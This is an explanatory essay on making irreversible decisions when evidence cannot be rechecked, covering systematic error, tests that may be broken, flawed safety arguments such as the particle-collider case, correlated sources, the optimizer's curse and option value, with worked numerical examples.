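# Irreversible decisions on evidence that cannot be rechecked

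## What does it mean to commit on evidence that cannot be rechecked?

An irreversible decision is one that is impossible or impractical to undo. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain, usually recommends gathering more evidence before making a decision like this, in case it is a mistake. That advice fails when nobody can gather more evidence or recheck what they have before choosing. If the source of the evidence errs in one direction, even a large number of favourable results could all be wrong. A government that has to answer a warning of attack can face this problem, and so can engineers who must launch on the tests they have. So can a company about to publish the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), since it cannot call back the copies that others download.

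The problem arises only when all three features are present. If the decision were easy to undo, one could commit and see what happens. If the evidence could be rechecked, one would recheck it. And if the evidence erred only at random, enough of it would settle the question, and the lack of a later check would make little difference.

### How final is final?

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that reversibility runs along a continuum, and that the useful question is how much a reversal would cost. Owners can often return developed land to its old state if they pay enough, and even a lost forest can come back, but nothing restores the people whom air pollution has killed. Jeff Bezos's division of decisions into two types is handy but leaves out these differences of degree. In his letters to shareholders as chief executive of Amazon, he called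 most decisions "two-way doors" and said that with the others "you can't get back to where you were before", as Gupta (2017) reported in *Fortune*. Sunstein also points out that time runs one way, so every act is irreversible if one describes it narrowly enough. A couple who spent July in Greece, for example, can never use that July for anything else. A definition that broad is useless for deciding when to take special precautions, and even a permanent loss may not call for them if it is as minor as a wisdom tooth. Decision-makers should worry about large losses that are also expensive or impossible to repair.

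The cost of undoing a decision changes over time, which is why Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, measures how revocable an action is by "time-dependent revoking costs". A city can cancel a planned bridge for little more than the price of the drawings, but once the piers stand in the river, cancelling costs a good part of the price of the bridge. The commitment point, after which nobody can undo the decision at an acceptable cost, lies somewhere in between. People can disagree about where it is for a bridge, but for a rocket it is roughly at lift-off.

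Not acting can also be irreversible. Sunstein gives the example of a five-year delay to oil drilling in Alaska, which permanently loses the oil that would have been available in those years. Inaction is therefore not automatically the safer choice, and scoring it as zero in an analysis is an assumption.

### Why a second look may be impossible

A recheck is a further test of the same fact, early enough to come before the commitment point. Several things can rule it out:

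- There is no time. A radar crew sees what looks like an incoming missile and has minutes to report it.
- Nobody can get back to the source. An informant in a closed country sends one message and then falls silent.
- The test destroys the sample. Striking a match proves that it would have lit, and leaves nothing to light.
- The cost is prohibitive. A second vaccine trial would take tens of thousands more volunteers, and no sponsor will pay for them.
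- The subject behaves differently when somebody tests it. A restaurant that expects the inspector has a clean kitchen that morning.

These obstacles leave a decision-maker in different positions. Someone with a box of matches can strike a few and infer something about the rest, but this is only indirect evidence about the match that matters. A restaurant inspector can easily repeat the test, but if every visit is announced, the kitchen will be clean each time. Repeating the test hardly helps without an independent check, meaning one that does not share the first test's sources of error. An unannounced visit or the local record of food poisoning would be such a check.

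After a disaster, people tend to confuse evidence that nobody could recheck with evidence that nobody did recheck. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology on accepting or rejecting items by measurement, mentions that an inspector might accept an item, reject it, or measure again. In a past decision, measuring again was a real option if a further test existed at the time, someone could have finished it before the commitment point, and it would have been worth doing. If so, the decision-maker chose to go without it. That choice may have been right, but it needs a defence other than "we could not check". That defence is particularly suspect when it rests on a deadline the decision-maker set, because the shortage of time is then partly of their own making, and moving the date may be all that a recheck requires.

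### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Whether repeating a measurement helps depends on the kind of error. JCGM, the joint committee of international bodies that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. Random error is usually assumed to average out to zero. The systematic errors that matter most for irreversible decisions are those that push every measurement in the same direction.

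If a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too heavy, averaging many readings won't correct it. Suppose the readings also scatter at random, with a standard deviation of about 1 kg. If *b* is the constant offset, *s* the standard deviation and *n* the number of readings, the typical error of the average is √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*). This is 2.24 kg for one reading and 2.00 kg for a hundred, because averaging reduces the scatter but not the offset. People ordinarily calculate the margin of error from the scatter alone, so after a hundred readings it is only about 0.2 kg either way. The owner therefore becomes more confident in an average that is still about 2 kg too high.

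Scatter is visible in the readings, but finding an offset requires something whose true value is already known, such as a certified 10 kg weight. The University of Tartu's *Uncertainty component accounting for random effects*, part of a course on chemical analysis, draws the same contrast: an analyst can estimate random effects without a reference value but needs one for systematic effects. It adds that quite a few sources of error that are systematic within a single day become random over several months. A laboratory with a year to spare can therefore average out a drift that a laboratory with one afternoon cannot. A shortage of time rules out the recheck and also leaves in place some errors that would have averaged out over a longer period.

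Metrologists correct for the offsets they know about. OIML's guide assumes that its user has already adjusted for every recognised significant systematic effect. Any effects that nobody has recognised remain uncorrected.

### A worked example

A test that sorts things into sound and defective can go wrong in two ways. A false pass is a defective item, plan or model that the test reports as sound. A false alarm is a report of danger or defect where there is none. (The plain words are safer than the technical ones. OIML gives "false positive" as another name for accepting a bad item, whereas a doctor who misses a disease has a false negative.)

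The guide gives the example of a factory that makes precision resistors, of which 10 in every 100 fall outside the permitted range. Inspection catches 9 of those 10 but also rejects 7 good resistors. Of the 84 that the factory accepts, 1 is bad, so the share of bad resistors falls from 10% to about 1%. To show that a particular accepted resistor is bad, someone has to measure it again with a much finer instrument. The factory can do that, but a decision-maker who has no recheck cannot, at least not in time.

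Suppose we have a single decision to make about a single item, which is sound with probability 0.8. Committing to it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 9 if it is defective, and holding back gains 0.

| | Sound (probability 0.8) | Defective (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | +1 | −9 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The example simplifies by putting all the outcomes on one scale. Sunstein argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they partly mean that it differs in kind from a loss of money, and the example leaves out that difference.

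The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 15 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 18 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. If the chance of rain is 10%, leaving it at home is the better option, with an expected value of 16.2. At 50%, that value falls to 9, and taking the umbrella is better. The two options are equal when the chance of rain is one in six.

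The item has a tie of the same sort. If *q* is the chance of a defect, the expected value of committing is

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 9 = 1 − 10*q*.

Committing and holding back have the same expected value, 0, when the chance of a defect, *q*, is 0.1. This break-even probability is, in general, the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The actual chance of a defect is 0.2, so committing has an expected value of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, and holding back is the better choice without further information.

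The loss of 9 reflects how irreversible a bad commitment is. If undoing it kept the total loss below 4, committing without a test would have a positive expected value, because the expected loss would be less than 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is the expected gain.

But there is a test. It passes 95% of sound items and 10% of defective ones. For a thousand such items, the results would on average be these:

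| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Defective | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The 20% chance of a defect is the prior probability, which is the probability before the result is known. Of the 780 items that pass, 20 are defective, so the updated probability of a defect after a pass is 20/780, or about 2.6%. The same figure can be calculated from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if the item is sound than if it is defective. For a pass, the ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a sound item by 9.5 gives odds of 38 to 1, which is again about a 2.6% chance of a defect.

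After a pass, the chance of a defect is 2.6%, well below the break-even 10%. Committing has an expected value of 0.974 × 1 − 0.026 × 9, or about +0.74, so one commits. After a fail, the chance of a defect is 180/220, or about 82%, so one holds back.

About one in 39 of these commitments will still lose 9. That loss is bad luck, and the decision was good because it made the best use of what anyone could know beforehand. Someone who ignores the test and commits regardless makes a bad decision, with an expected value of −1.0, but will come out ahead four times in five. A single outcome is therefore poor evidence of whether the decision was good.

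A real objection to using expected value here is that someone who commits once gets either +1 or −9, never 0.74. Hansson argues that the usual case for maximising expected value depends on the long run. A rule that minimises expected road deaths will fairly reliably minimise actual ones, because there are so many accidents that chance evens out. A 0.1% risk of killing fifty people has a lower expected toll than a 10% risk of killing one (0.05 deaths against 0.1), but Hansson sees no compelling reason to choose on that basis when the decision is taken in isolation. He allows that one can adopt the rule for a large group of decisions so that the results even out, though no group is large enough to even out a nuclear war.

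Expected value can be defended without appealing to the long run. Anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions already chooses as if maximising the expected value of something, even in a one-off choice. On this view, the 9 must already include any extra weight the decision-maker gives to an irreparable disaster. That seems a fair way to read the example, but it makes the 9 a value judgement, and two careful people could choose different numbers.

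Whatever the exact figure, the choice here depends on the test result. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two threshold probabilities for physicians and showed that a diagnostic test is worth doing only between them. For this item, and a test that costs nothing, the same reasoning puts the thresholds at prior chances of a defect of about 0.6% and 51%. Below that range one would commit even after a fail, and above it one would hold back even after a pass. This item's prior of 20% is well inside the range. A pass raises the expected value of committing from −1.0 to +0.74. The gain, the loss and the prior stay the same, so the whole increase depends on the claim that the test passes 95% of sound items and only 10% of defective ones. If the test were broken and passed everything, the chance of a defect after a pass would still be 20%, and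 committing would still be a mistake.

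## How much should a good result count when the test may be wrong?

In the worked example, a pass made committing worthwhile, but the calculation assumed that the test worked. In practice, a gauge can jam, a technician can wire a sensor backwards, or a program can report no errors because it never opened the file. The fault probability, *f*, is the chance that the test is broken and passes everything.

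### One pass from a doubtful test

Imagine a thousand people who each have one item and one test of their own, and suppose that *f* is 0.1, so that 100 of the tests are broken. On average, their results would be these:

| | Working test | Broken test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, passes | 684 | 80 | 764 |
| Defective, passes | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Fails | 198 | 0 | 198 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

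Of the 802 items that pass, 38 are defective, so an item that passes has about a 4.7% chance of being defective, compared with 2.6% when every test works. Broken tests are a tenth of the total but produce more than half of the false passes, and a pass from a broken test looks the same as a pass from a working one.

For any value of *f*, a sound item passes with probability 0.95(1 − *f*) + *f*, and a defective one with probability 0.10(1 − *f*) + *f*. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a pass, and the rest follows as before:

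| *f* | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of a defect after a pass | Expected value of committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 2.6% | +0.74 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.7% | +0.53 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 8.7% | +0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 12.4% | −0.24 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 20% | −1.00 |

Somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, committing stops being worthwhile. The break-even chance of a defect is 10%, which is odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a sound item. The prior odds are 4 to 1, so a pass has to multiply them by at least 9/4 = 2.25. It does exactly that when

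0.95 + 0.05*f* = 2.25 × (0.10 + 0.90*f*),

which gives *f* ≈ 0.37. If the test is more likely than that to be broken, one should hold back even after a pass. There is then no point in running it once, because the decision will be the same whatever the result.

That threshold is fairly forgiving, because committing can be right even if you think there is a one-in-three chance that the test is broken. It is this forgiving because a bad commitment loses only 9. If it lost 99, the break-even chance of a defect would be 1%, and a single pass would not be enough even from a test that is certain to work.

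Doubt about the test changes only how much a pass should count. A test broken in this way never fails anything, so any fail must come from a working test, and the chance of a defect after a fail is still about 82%.

### Why more passes stop helping

Running the test again after a doubtful pass is very effective if the test is certain to work and its errors are random from one run to the next. Three passes in a row then reduce the chance of a defect to 0.03%. If there is a 10% chance that the test doesn't work (*f* = 0.1), three passes leave the chance of a defect at 2.8%, almost a hundred times higher. This is because a systematic error present in the first run is also present in the other two.

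The likelihood ratio of *n* passes in a row is

((1 − *f*) × 0.95ⁿ + *f*) / ((1 − *f*) × 0.10ⁿ + *f*).

The top of the ratio is a probability, so it is never more than 1. The bottom is never less than *f*, because a broken test always passes a defective item. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/*f*. With *f* = 0.1 the limit is 10, so odds of 4 to 1 can rise to 40 to 1 at most, and at least a 2.4% chance of a defect remains after any number of passes. Someone who stands to lose 99 would need odds of 99 to 1, so no run of passes on this instrument would justify committing. For passes to be enough, *f* would have to be below 4/99, or about 4%.

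In this example, a long run of passes is a worse sign than a short one. The chance of a defect is lowest after three passes. It is back up to 3.8% after ten and about 13% after fifty, so somebody who would have committed after the third pass should hold back after the fiftieth. A working test fails a sound item one time in twenty, so fifty straight passes suggest that the test can't fail anything, in which case they carry no information about the item. If the fourth run fails after three passes, the chance of a defect drops to about 0.5%, because the fail shows that the test works and the three passes then count in full. If the fourth run passes too, the chance stays at about 2.9%.

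Not every fault would show up in the results this way. The broken test might ignore the item's condition but still fail 5% of items at random. Its results on any item would then look just like a working test's results on a sound one. The likelihood ratio would climb towards 1/*f*, and no mixture of passes and fails could take it higher. This is probably the more worrying kind of fault, because the record looks normal. The makers of the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror had a similar problem, because their test device was misassembled but its readings agreed with one another.

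One pass on each of two separate instruments is better evidence than any number of passes in a row on one. Suppose the second instrument also has a one-in-ten chance of being broken, independently of the first. One pass on each multiplies the odds against a defect by 5.0 twice, to about 101 to 1, which leaves a 1.0% chance of a defect.

### A calculation can be broken too

Some decisions rest on a calculation instead of a physical test, usually because the event in question has never happened. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe when a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their answer is that the report gives the chance of the catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the soundness of the argument, the probability that matters is

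P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

The report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. This brings the total risk to about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

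The same formula applies to the item. With *f* = 0.1, a pass leaves a 12.5% chance that the test is broken, in which case the chance of a defect is still 20%. It leaves an 87.5% chance that the test works, in which case the chance of a defect is 2.6%. The overall chance of a defect is again 4.7%. A fault probability of 0.1 roughly doubles the item's risk, while a much smaller chance of error multiplies the report's risk by a thousand because the report's own figure is so small. If a report put the risk at 10%, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would hardly change it.

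How often are scientific arguments flawed? Ord and colleagues start from retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers. An analysis of a large biomedical database estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. The authors treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers never meet the standard for retraction. They also divide the possible failures into three, so that an analyst can consider each separately:

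- The calculation may contain a slip. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1–2% of administrations, although lives depend on them, and the authors take one error per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess for risk analysts.
- The model may omit something. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.
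- The background theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from its heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was adding more heat.

The probability that the whole argument is sound is the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculation is correct.

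### The collider case

Their main case is the safety of particle accelerators, which some critics feared might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York started up, physicists calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. If each of the roughly thirty steps in their argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

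Part of the case for safety turned out to be flawed. It held that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth has survived them. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival is not good evidence, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Survival is therefore a test that passes everything. They corrected for this and arrived at an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years on the flawed argument.

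The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an accelerator at CERN near Geneva, raised fears of black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the main safety analysis, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so such a figure means little more than that the argument, if correct, effectively rules out the danger.

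The written analysis gave no probability and was much more robust than the spoken figure suggests. It made three arguments, each of which mattered only if the previous one failed. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably also be unable to lose their electric charge, and the collider's black holes could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays are harmless only if they lost it. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The three arguments together are far stronger than any one alone, as Ord and colleagues agree, for the same reason that a second instrument was better than a second run.

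They still thought that the safety report should not settle the question. They consider a society that would accept an expected toll of 1,000 deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a number that low.

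Whether this is convincing depends on the last probability, P(*X*|not *A*). A mistake in an argument for safety only returns us to what we should have believed without the argument, and a physicist might reasonably say that this probability was already far below 0.15%. The paper argues that somebody has to make that case explicitly. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this does little to settle the disagreement, because the same outcome would have been almost certain even if the risk had been as high as one in ten thousand.

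### Are these probabilities arbitrary?

A natural objection is that any probability given to an unknown error is a guess, because by definition nobody knows what the error is. Ord and colleagues concede much of this, saying that accurate values are highly unlikely to be available and that we have very little idea what to put for P(*X*|not *A*).

But leaving the term out is also a guess, because it sets the chance of error at zero, the one value that is certainly wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related reply, using the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers routinely have to get imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and when doing nothing is just one more option, they have no alternative to using them.

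The better reply, to my mind's eye of any practical decision, is that one rarely needs the exact number.

 

For the item, one only has to judge whether *f* is above or below 37%. Someone who thinks it is between 5% and 15% can commit after a pass without a more precise estimate. The LHC calculation works the same way, starting from the risk society would accept and working out how reliable the argument would need to be. This approach is less useful when the plausible range includes the threshold, say from 20% to 60%, because the decision then requires other rules. There are also ways to measure *f*, at least for tests that can be tried on known defects.

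An unknown error could have made the estimate too high or too low. For a middling estimate, the two possibilities may roughly cancel. For an estimate of one in a billion they can't, because the true probability could be much higher but hardly any lower. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives an exception. If a billion people enter a lottery, the chance that Bob wins is one in a billion, even if we have misunderstood how the lottery works. The draw may be rigged, but we have no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. The effect of a possible error depends on what the probability would be if the argument failed, and the item's would return to 20% while Bob's would still be one in a billion.

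Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning doesn't count against everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping it will destroy the world, but they answer that, with no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is right. The remaining 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million still brings the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

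### When sources share their errors

It was generous to assume that the two instruments above had unrelated faults. Instruments can come from the same factory, and experts read the same papers and learn the same methods. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that sources with related errors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, often a very small number.

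The simplest case takes a few lines. Suppose that *n* sources each estimate the same quantity, that their errors have the same standard deviation *s*, and that any two errors have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The average of the *n* estimates has variance (the square of its standard deviation)

(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

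The average of *k* independent sources would have variance *s*²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the *n* related ones are worth:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| Number of sources | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.2 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
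| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 |
| Limit | none | 5 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between experts' errors makes a hundred experts less informative than five independent ones. At 0.5, a hundred are less informative than two. If five experts have already given their views and the correlation is 0.5, a sixth whose errors are equally correlated adds the equivalent of 0.05 of an independent expert, while one whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds the equivalent of a whole one.

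Repeated readings on one instrument are an extreme case. Suppose the offsets of a factory's bathroom scales have a standard deviation of 2 kg, and repeated readings on any one scale have a standard deviation of 1 kg. Two readings on the same scale share its offset, which accounts for four-fifths of the variance of their errors, so the correlation *r* between those errors is 0.8. Any number of readings on that scale is worth at most 1.25 readings on different scales.

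*On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) examines the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict quantities such as growth and inflation. It finds that averaging more forecasts improves accuracy, but with sharply diminishing gains. It attributes this to how widely the forecasters' errors vary and how strongly they depend on one another. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call it surprising how little an additional correlated expert usually adds.

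The formula is hard to use because it requires knowing *r*. For economic forecasts, we can estimate *r* by comparing years of predictions with what happened. For a decision that comes up once, there may be no such record. Agreement among the sources cannot replace it, because ten experts will agree closely whether they are all right or all share the same mistake.

### The best-looking option

Often a decision-maker has several candidates, such as ten designs for a bridge, rather than a single item to accept or reject, and commits to the one with the best estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the decision-maker should then expect the chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate, even when none of the estimates is biased.

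The simplest case in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has three options, each with a true value of 0. The estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the decision-maker picks the highest of the three, which averages 0.85. Since the true value is 0, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It rises to 1.54 with ten options and, according to the paper, to about 2 with thirty.

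Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect is general. The chosen option, which is the one with the highest estimate, has a true value no higher than that of the truly best option and an estimate no lower. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option is. Because the estimates are unbiased, the error in the truly best option's estimate averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate must average zero or more.

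Options with equal true values are the worst case. If one is clearly better than the rest, it will usually win on merit and there is less room for luck. Smith and Winkler also worked out the disappointment for three options whose true values are a distance Δ apart, but an error in their simulation made the published figures too low. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the right ones:

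| Δ, in standard deviations of the estimates | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1, the original figure was less than half the corrected one, so the mistake happened to make the problem look smaller than it was. A reader at a consulting firm noticed the mistake, which is a good example of the calculation errors that Ord and colleagues have in mind.

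Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse does not mean the decision-maker is choosing badly. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the mistake is to believe that estimate. That mistake matters less to someone who has to pick an option than to someone who can also hold back, because whether to commit at all depends on the estimate. When three designs are all worthless, the highest of their estimates still averages 0.85, which looks better than the 0 from holding back.

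Companies that run online experiments have the same problem. Mudd and colleagues (2025) describe how estimates come out too high when a company uses the same experiments to choose a product change and to measure its effect. The company can avoid this by running a new experiment on the chosen change, because the new result played no part in the choice. When such a recheck is impossible, the decision-maker has to correct the original estimate instead.

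### Shrinking the estimate, and what that leaves

The correction that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior estimate, meaning what one would have expected of such an option before analysing it. They call this "disciplined skepticism". When the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the revised estimate is a weighted average:

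revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean,

where α = 1 / (1 + (*s*/*t*)²), *s* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error, and *t* is the standard deviation of true values among options of this kind. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves towards the prior mean, which is why statisticians call this shrinkage.

Suppose options of some kind have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A careful study of option A, with an error of 0.5, estimates its value at 1.2. A rough study of option B, with an error of 2, estimates its value at 2.0. Multiplying these estimates by their weights, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, gives revised estimates of 0.96 and 0.40. A is therefore the better choice, even though B had the higher original estimate. When estimates differ in reliability, taking them at face value can lead to choosing the wrong option as well as to disappointment.

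Picking the option with the highest revised estimate does not bring the curse back, provided the prior and the error sizes are right. The original estimates are unbiased for a given set of true values, which the decision-maker does not know. The revised ones are unbiased given the original estimates the decision-maker has when choosing, so the chosen option's revised value already allows for the chance that it ranked highest by luck.

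A prior that is too optimistic will shrink the estimates towards the wrong value. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions should come from, and for a new kind of project there may be no population of similar projects to supply them.

Even a perfect prior leaves errors that all the options share. Smith and Winkler note that estimates for different options often share elements. Rival plans for developing an oil field, for instance, may all use the same figure for the oil in the ground. Shared errors make the curse milder, because an error that raises every estimate equally does not change which option is chosen. But if the oil figure is too high, every plan looks better than it is, and comparing the plans will not reveal the error.

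Suppose the careful study of option A used equipment that adds 1 to the measured value of every option. The estimate of 1.2 should have been 0.2. Shrinkage turns 1.2 into 0.96, while the right revised value is 0.16, so four-fifths of the bias survives. If holding back would keep something worth 0.5, the decision-maker wrongly commits to A. The formula assumes that errors average out to zero, but here they average 1. An analyst who suspects a shared bias can include it in the model, with a probability for each possible size, and this will rightly make the revised estimates less confident. Finding the size of the bias requires different equipment or, as with the bathroom scale, a known reference value.

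## When is it worth waiting before committing?

Getting different equipment or a reference value takes time. A decision-maker who is able to delay can commit now, give up permanently, or wait to learn more before choosing. Waiting usually has drawbacks, so it makes sense only if the value of what one learns outweighs them.

### The irreversibility effect

Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can itself reduce the expected benefit of going ahead. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

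Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain it with a model of two periods. The owner of some wild land can develop it now or leave it alone. Developed land stays developed. If the owner leaves it wild, they can choose again in the second period, and by then they will know how valuable the wild land is, perhaps because a plant on it turned out to be useful. Let *W* be the second-period value of keeping the land wild and *D* the value of developing it then. An owner who forgets that they will learn something picks whichever use looks better on average, and so values the future of the undeveloped land at max(E[*W*], E[*D*]), where E means the expected value. An owner who remembers it will pick the better use in each case, which gives E[max(*W*, *D*)]. Choosing case by case can't do worse than choosing once for all cases, so

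E[max(*W*, *D*)] ≥ max(E[*W*], E[*D*]).

Quasi-option value is the value of what one can still learn by not committing yet. Land that the owner has already developed has none, because no discovery can change its use. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) examined how quasi-option value relates to the ordinary value of information. It is the value of information on the condition that the owner has not yet developed the land.

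Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a simple numerical example. A project costs 1 and pays back either 2 or nothing, with equal probability. Its expected net value is 0, so an investor who ignores learning is indifferent. An investor who can wait a year to learn the outcome will invest only in the good case, gaining 1 half the time, so waiting is worth 0.5 in next year's money. If the good outcome instead pays 4, investing today has an expected net value of 1, but waiting is worth 1.5 next year. Waiting is then better as long as a unit next year is worth more than two-thirds of a unit today.

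No one in these examples is risk-averse. The investor waits only because waiting gives a higher average outcome. The irreversibility effect is therefore narrower than the precautionary principle, since it favours caution only where someone will learn something in time to use it.

Fisher and Hanemann also applied their model, using partly hypothetical figures, to a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial, so breeders might use it to produce corn that farmers don't have to replant every year, but only if its habitat survives. The expected future benefit of developing the land was about $3.1 billion, against $0.8 billion for preserving it. The option value was still $328 million, so the owner should develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that.

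Estimates from real decisions are scarce. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality at a lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up a year of learning was on average more than 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement. Option value depends heavily on the case, so it is worth calculating.

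### What a later check would be worth

In the running example with a fault probability of 0.1, an item that passes has a 4.7% chance of being defective, and committing to it now has an expected value of 0.526. Suppose that a perfect check, which always reveals whether the item is defective, will be available before the commitment point. It will find the item sound 95.3% of the time, in which case one commits and gains 1. Otherwise one holds back and gets 0. Waiting for the check therefore has an expected value of 0.953, about 0.43 more than committing now. It is worth waiting only if the check's price and the losses from the delay add up to no more than this difference.

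Multiplying the loss of 9 by the 4.7% chance that the check will prevent it gives the same figure. This calculation applies whenever one would otherwise commit. If one would otherwise hold back, the check is worth 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance of a defect, because it may show that the item is sound. A perfect check is therefore worth most, 0.9, when *q* is 10%, the break-even probability at which committing and holding back have the same expected value.

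Doubt about the first test makes the check more valuable at first, because it brings the decision closer to the point where committing and holding back are equally good. The check is worth 0.23 if the first test is certain to work and 0.79 if *f* is 0.3. A larger possible loss also makes the check more valuable, but never worth more than the gain of 1, because one can always avoid the loss by not committing. If a bad commitment lost 99, for example, one would hold back after a single pass, and the perfect check would be worth 0.95.

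Most real checks are imperfect, so the second instrument in the table has its own one-in-ten chance of being broken, whether or not the first one is. The last column shows how likely losing the opportunity during the wait would have to be for waiting to be no better than committing now.

| What one waits for | Gain over committing now | Chance of losing the opportunity that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
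| A perfect check | 0.43 | 45% |
| One run on a second instrument | 0.30 | 37% |
| One more run on the same instrument | 0.14 | 21% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |

If the same instrument passes the item a second time, a third run is not worth waiting for, because one would commit whatever the result. Even a fail, which would prove that the instrument works, would leave the chance of a defect at about 4.7%.

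### Two measures of option value

Economists have a similar idea about business investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that companies can't recover most of what they invest but can often delay investing it. Dixit and Pindyck develop this in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), comparing an investment opportunity to a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so they count the lost option as part of the cost of investing.

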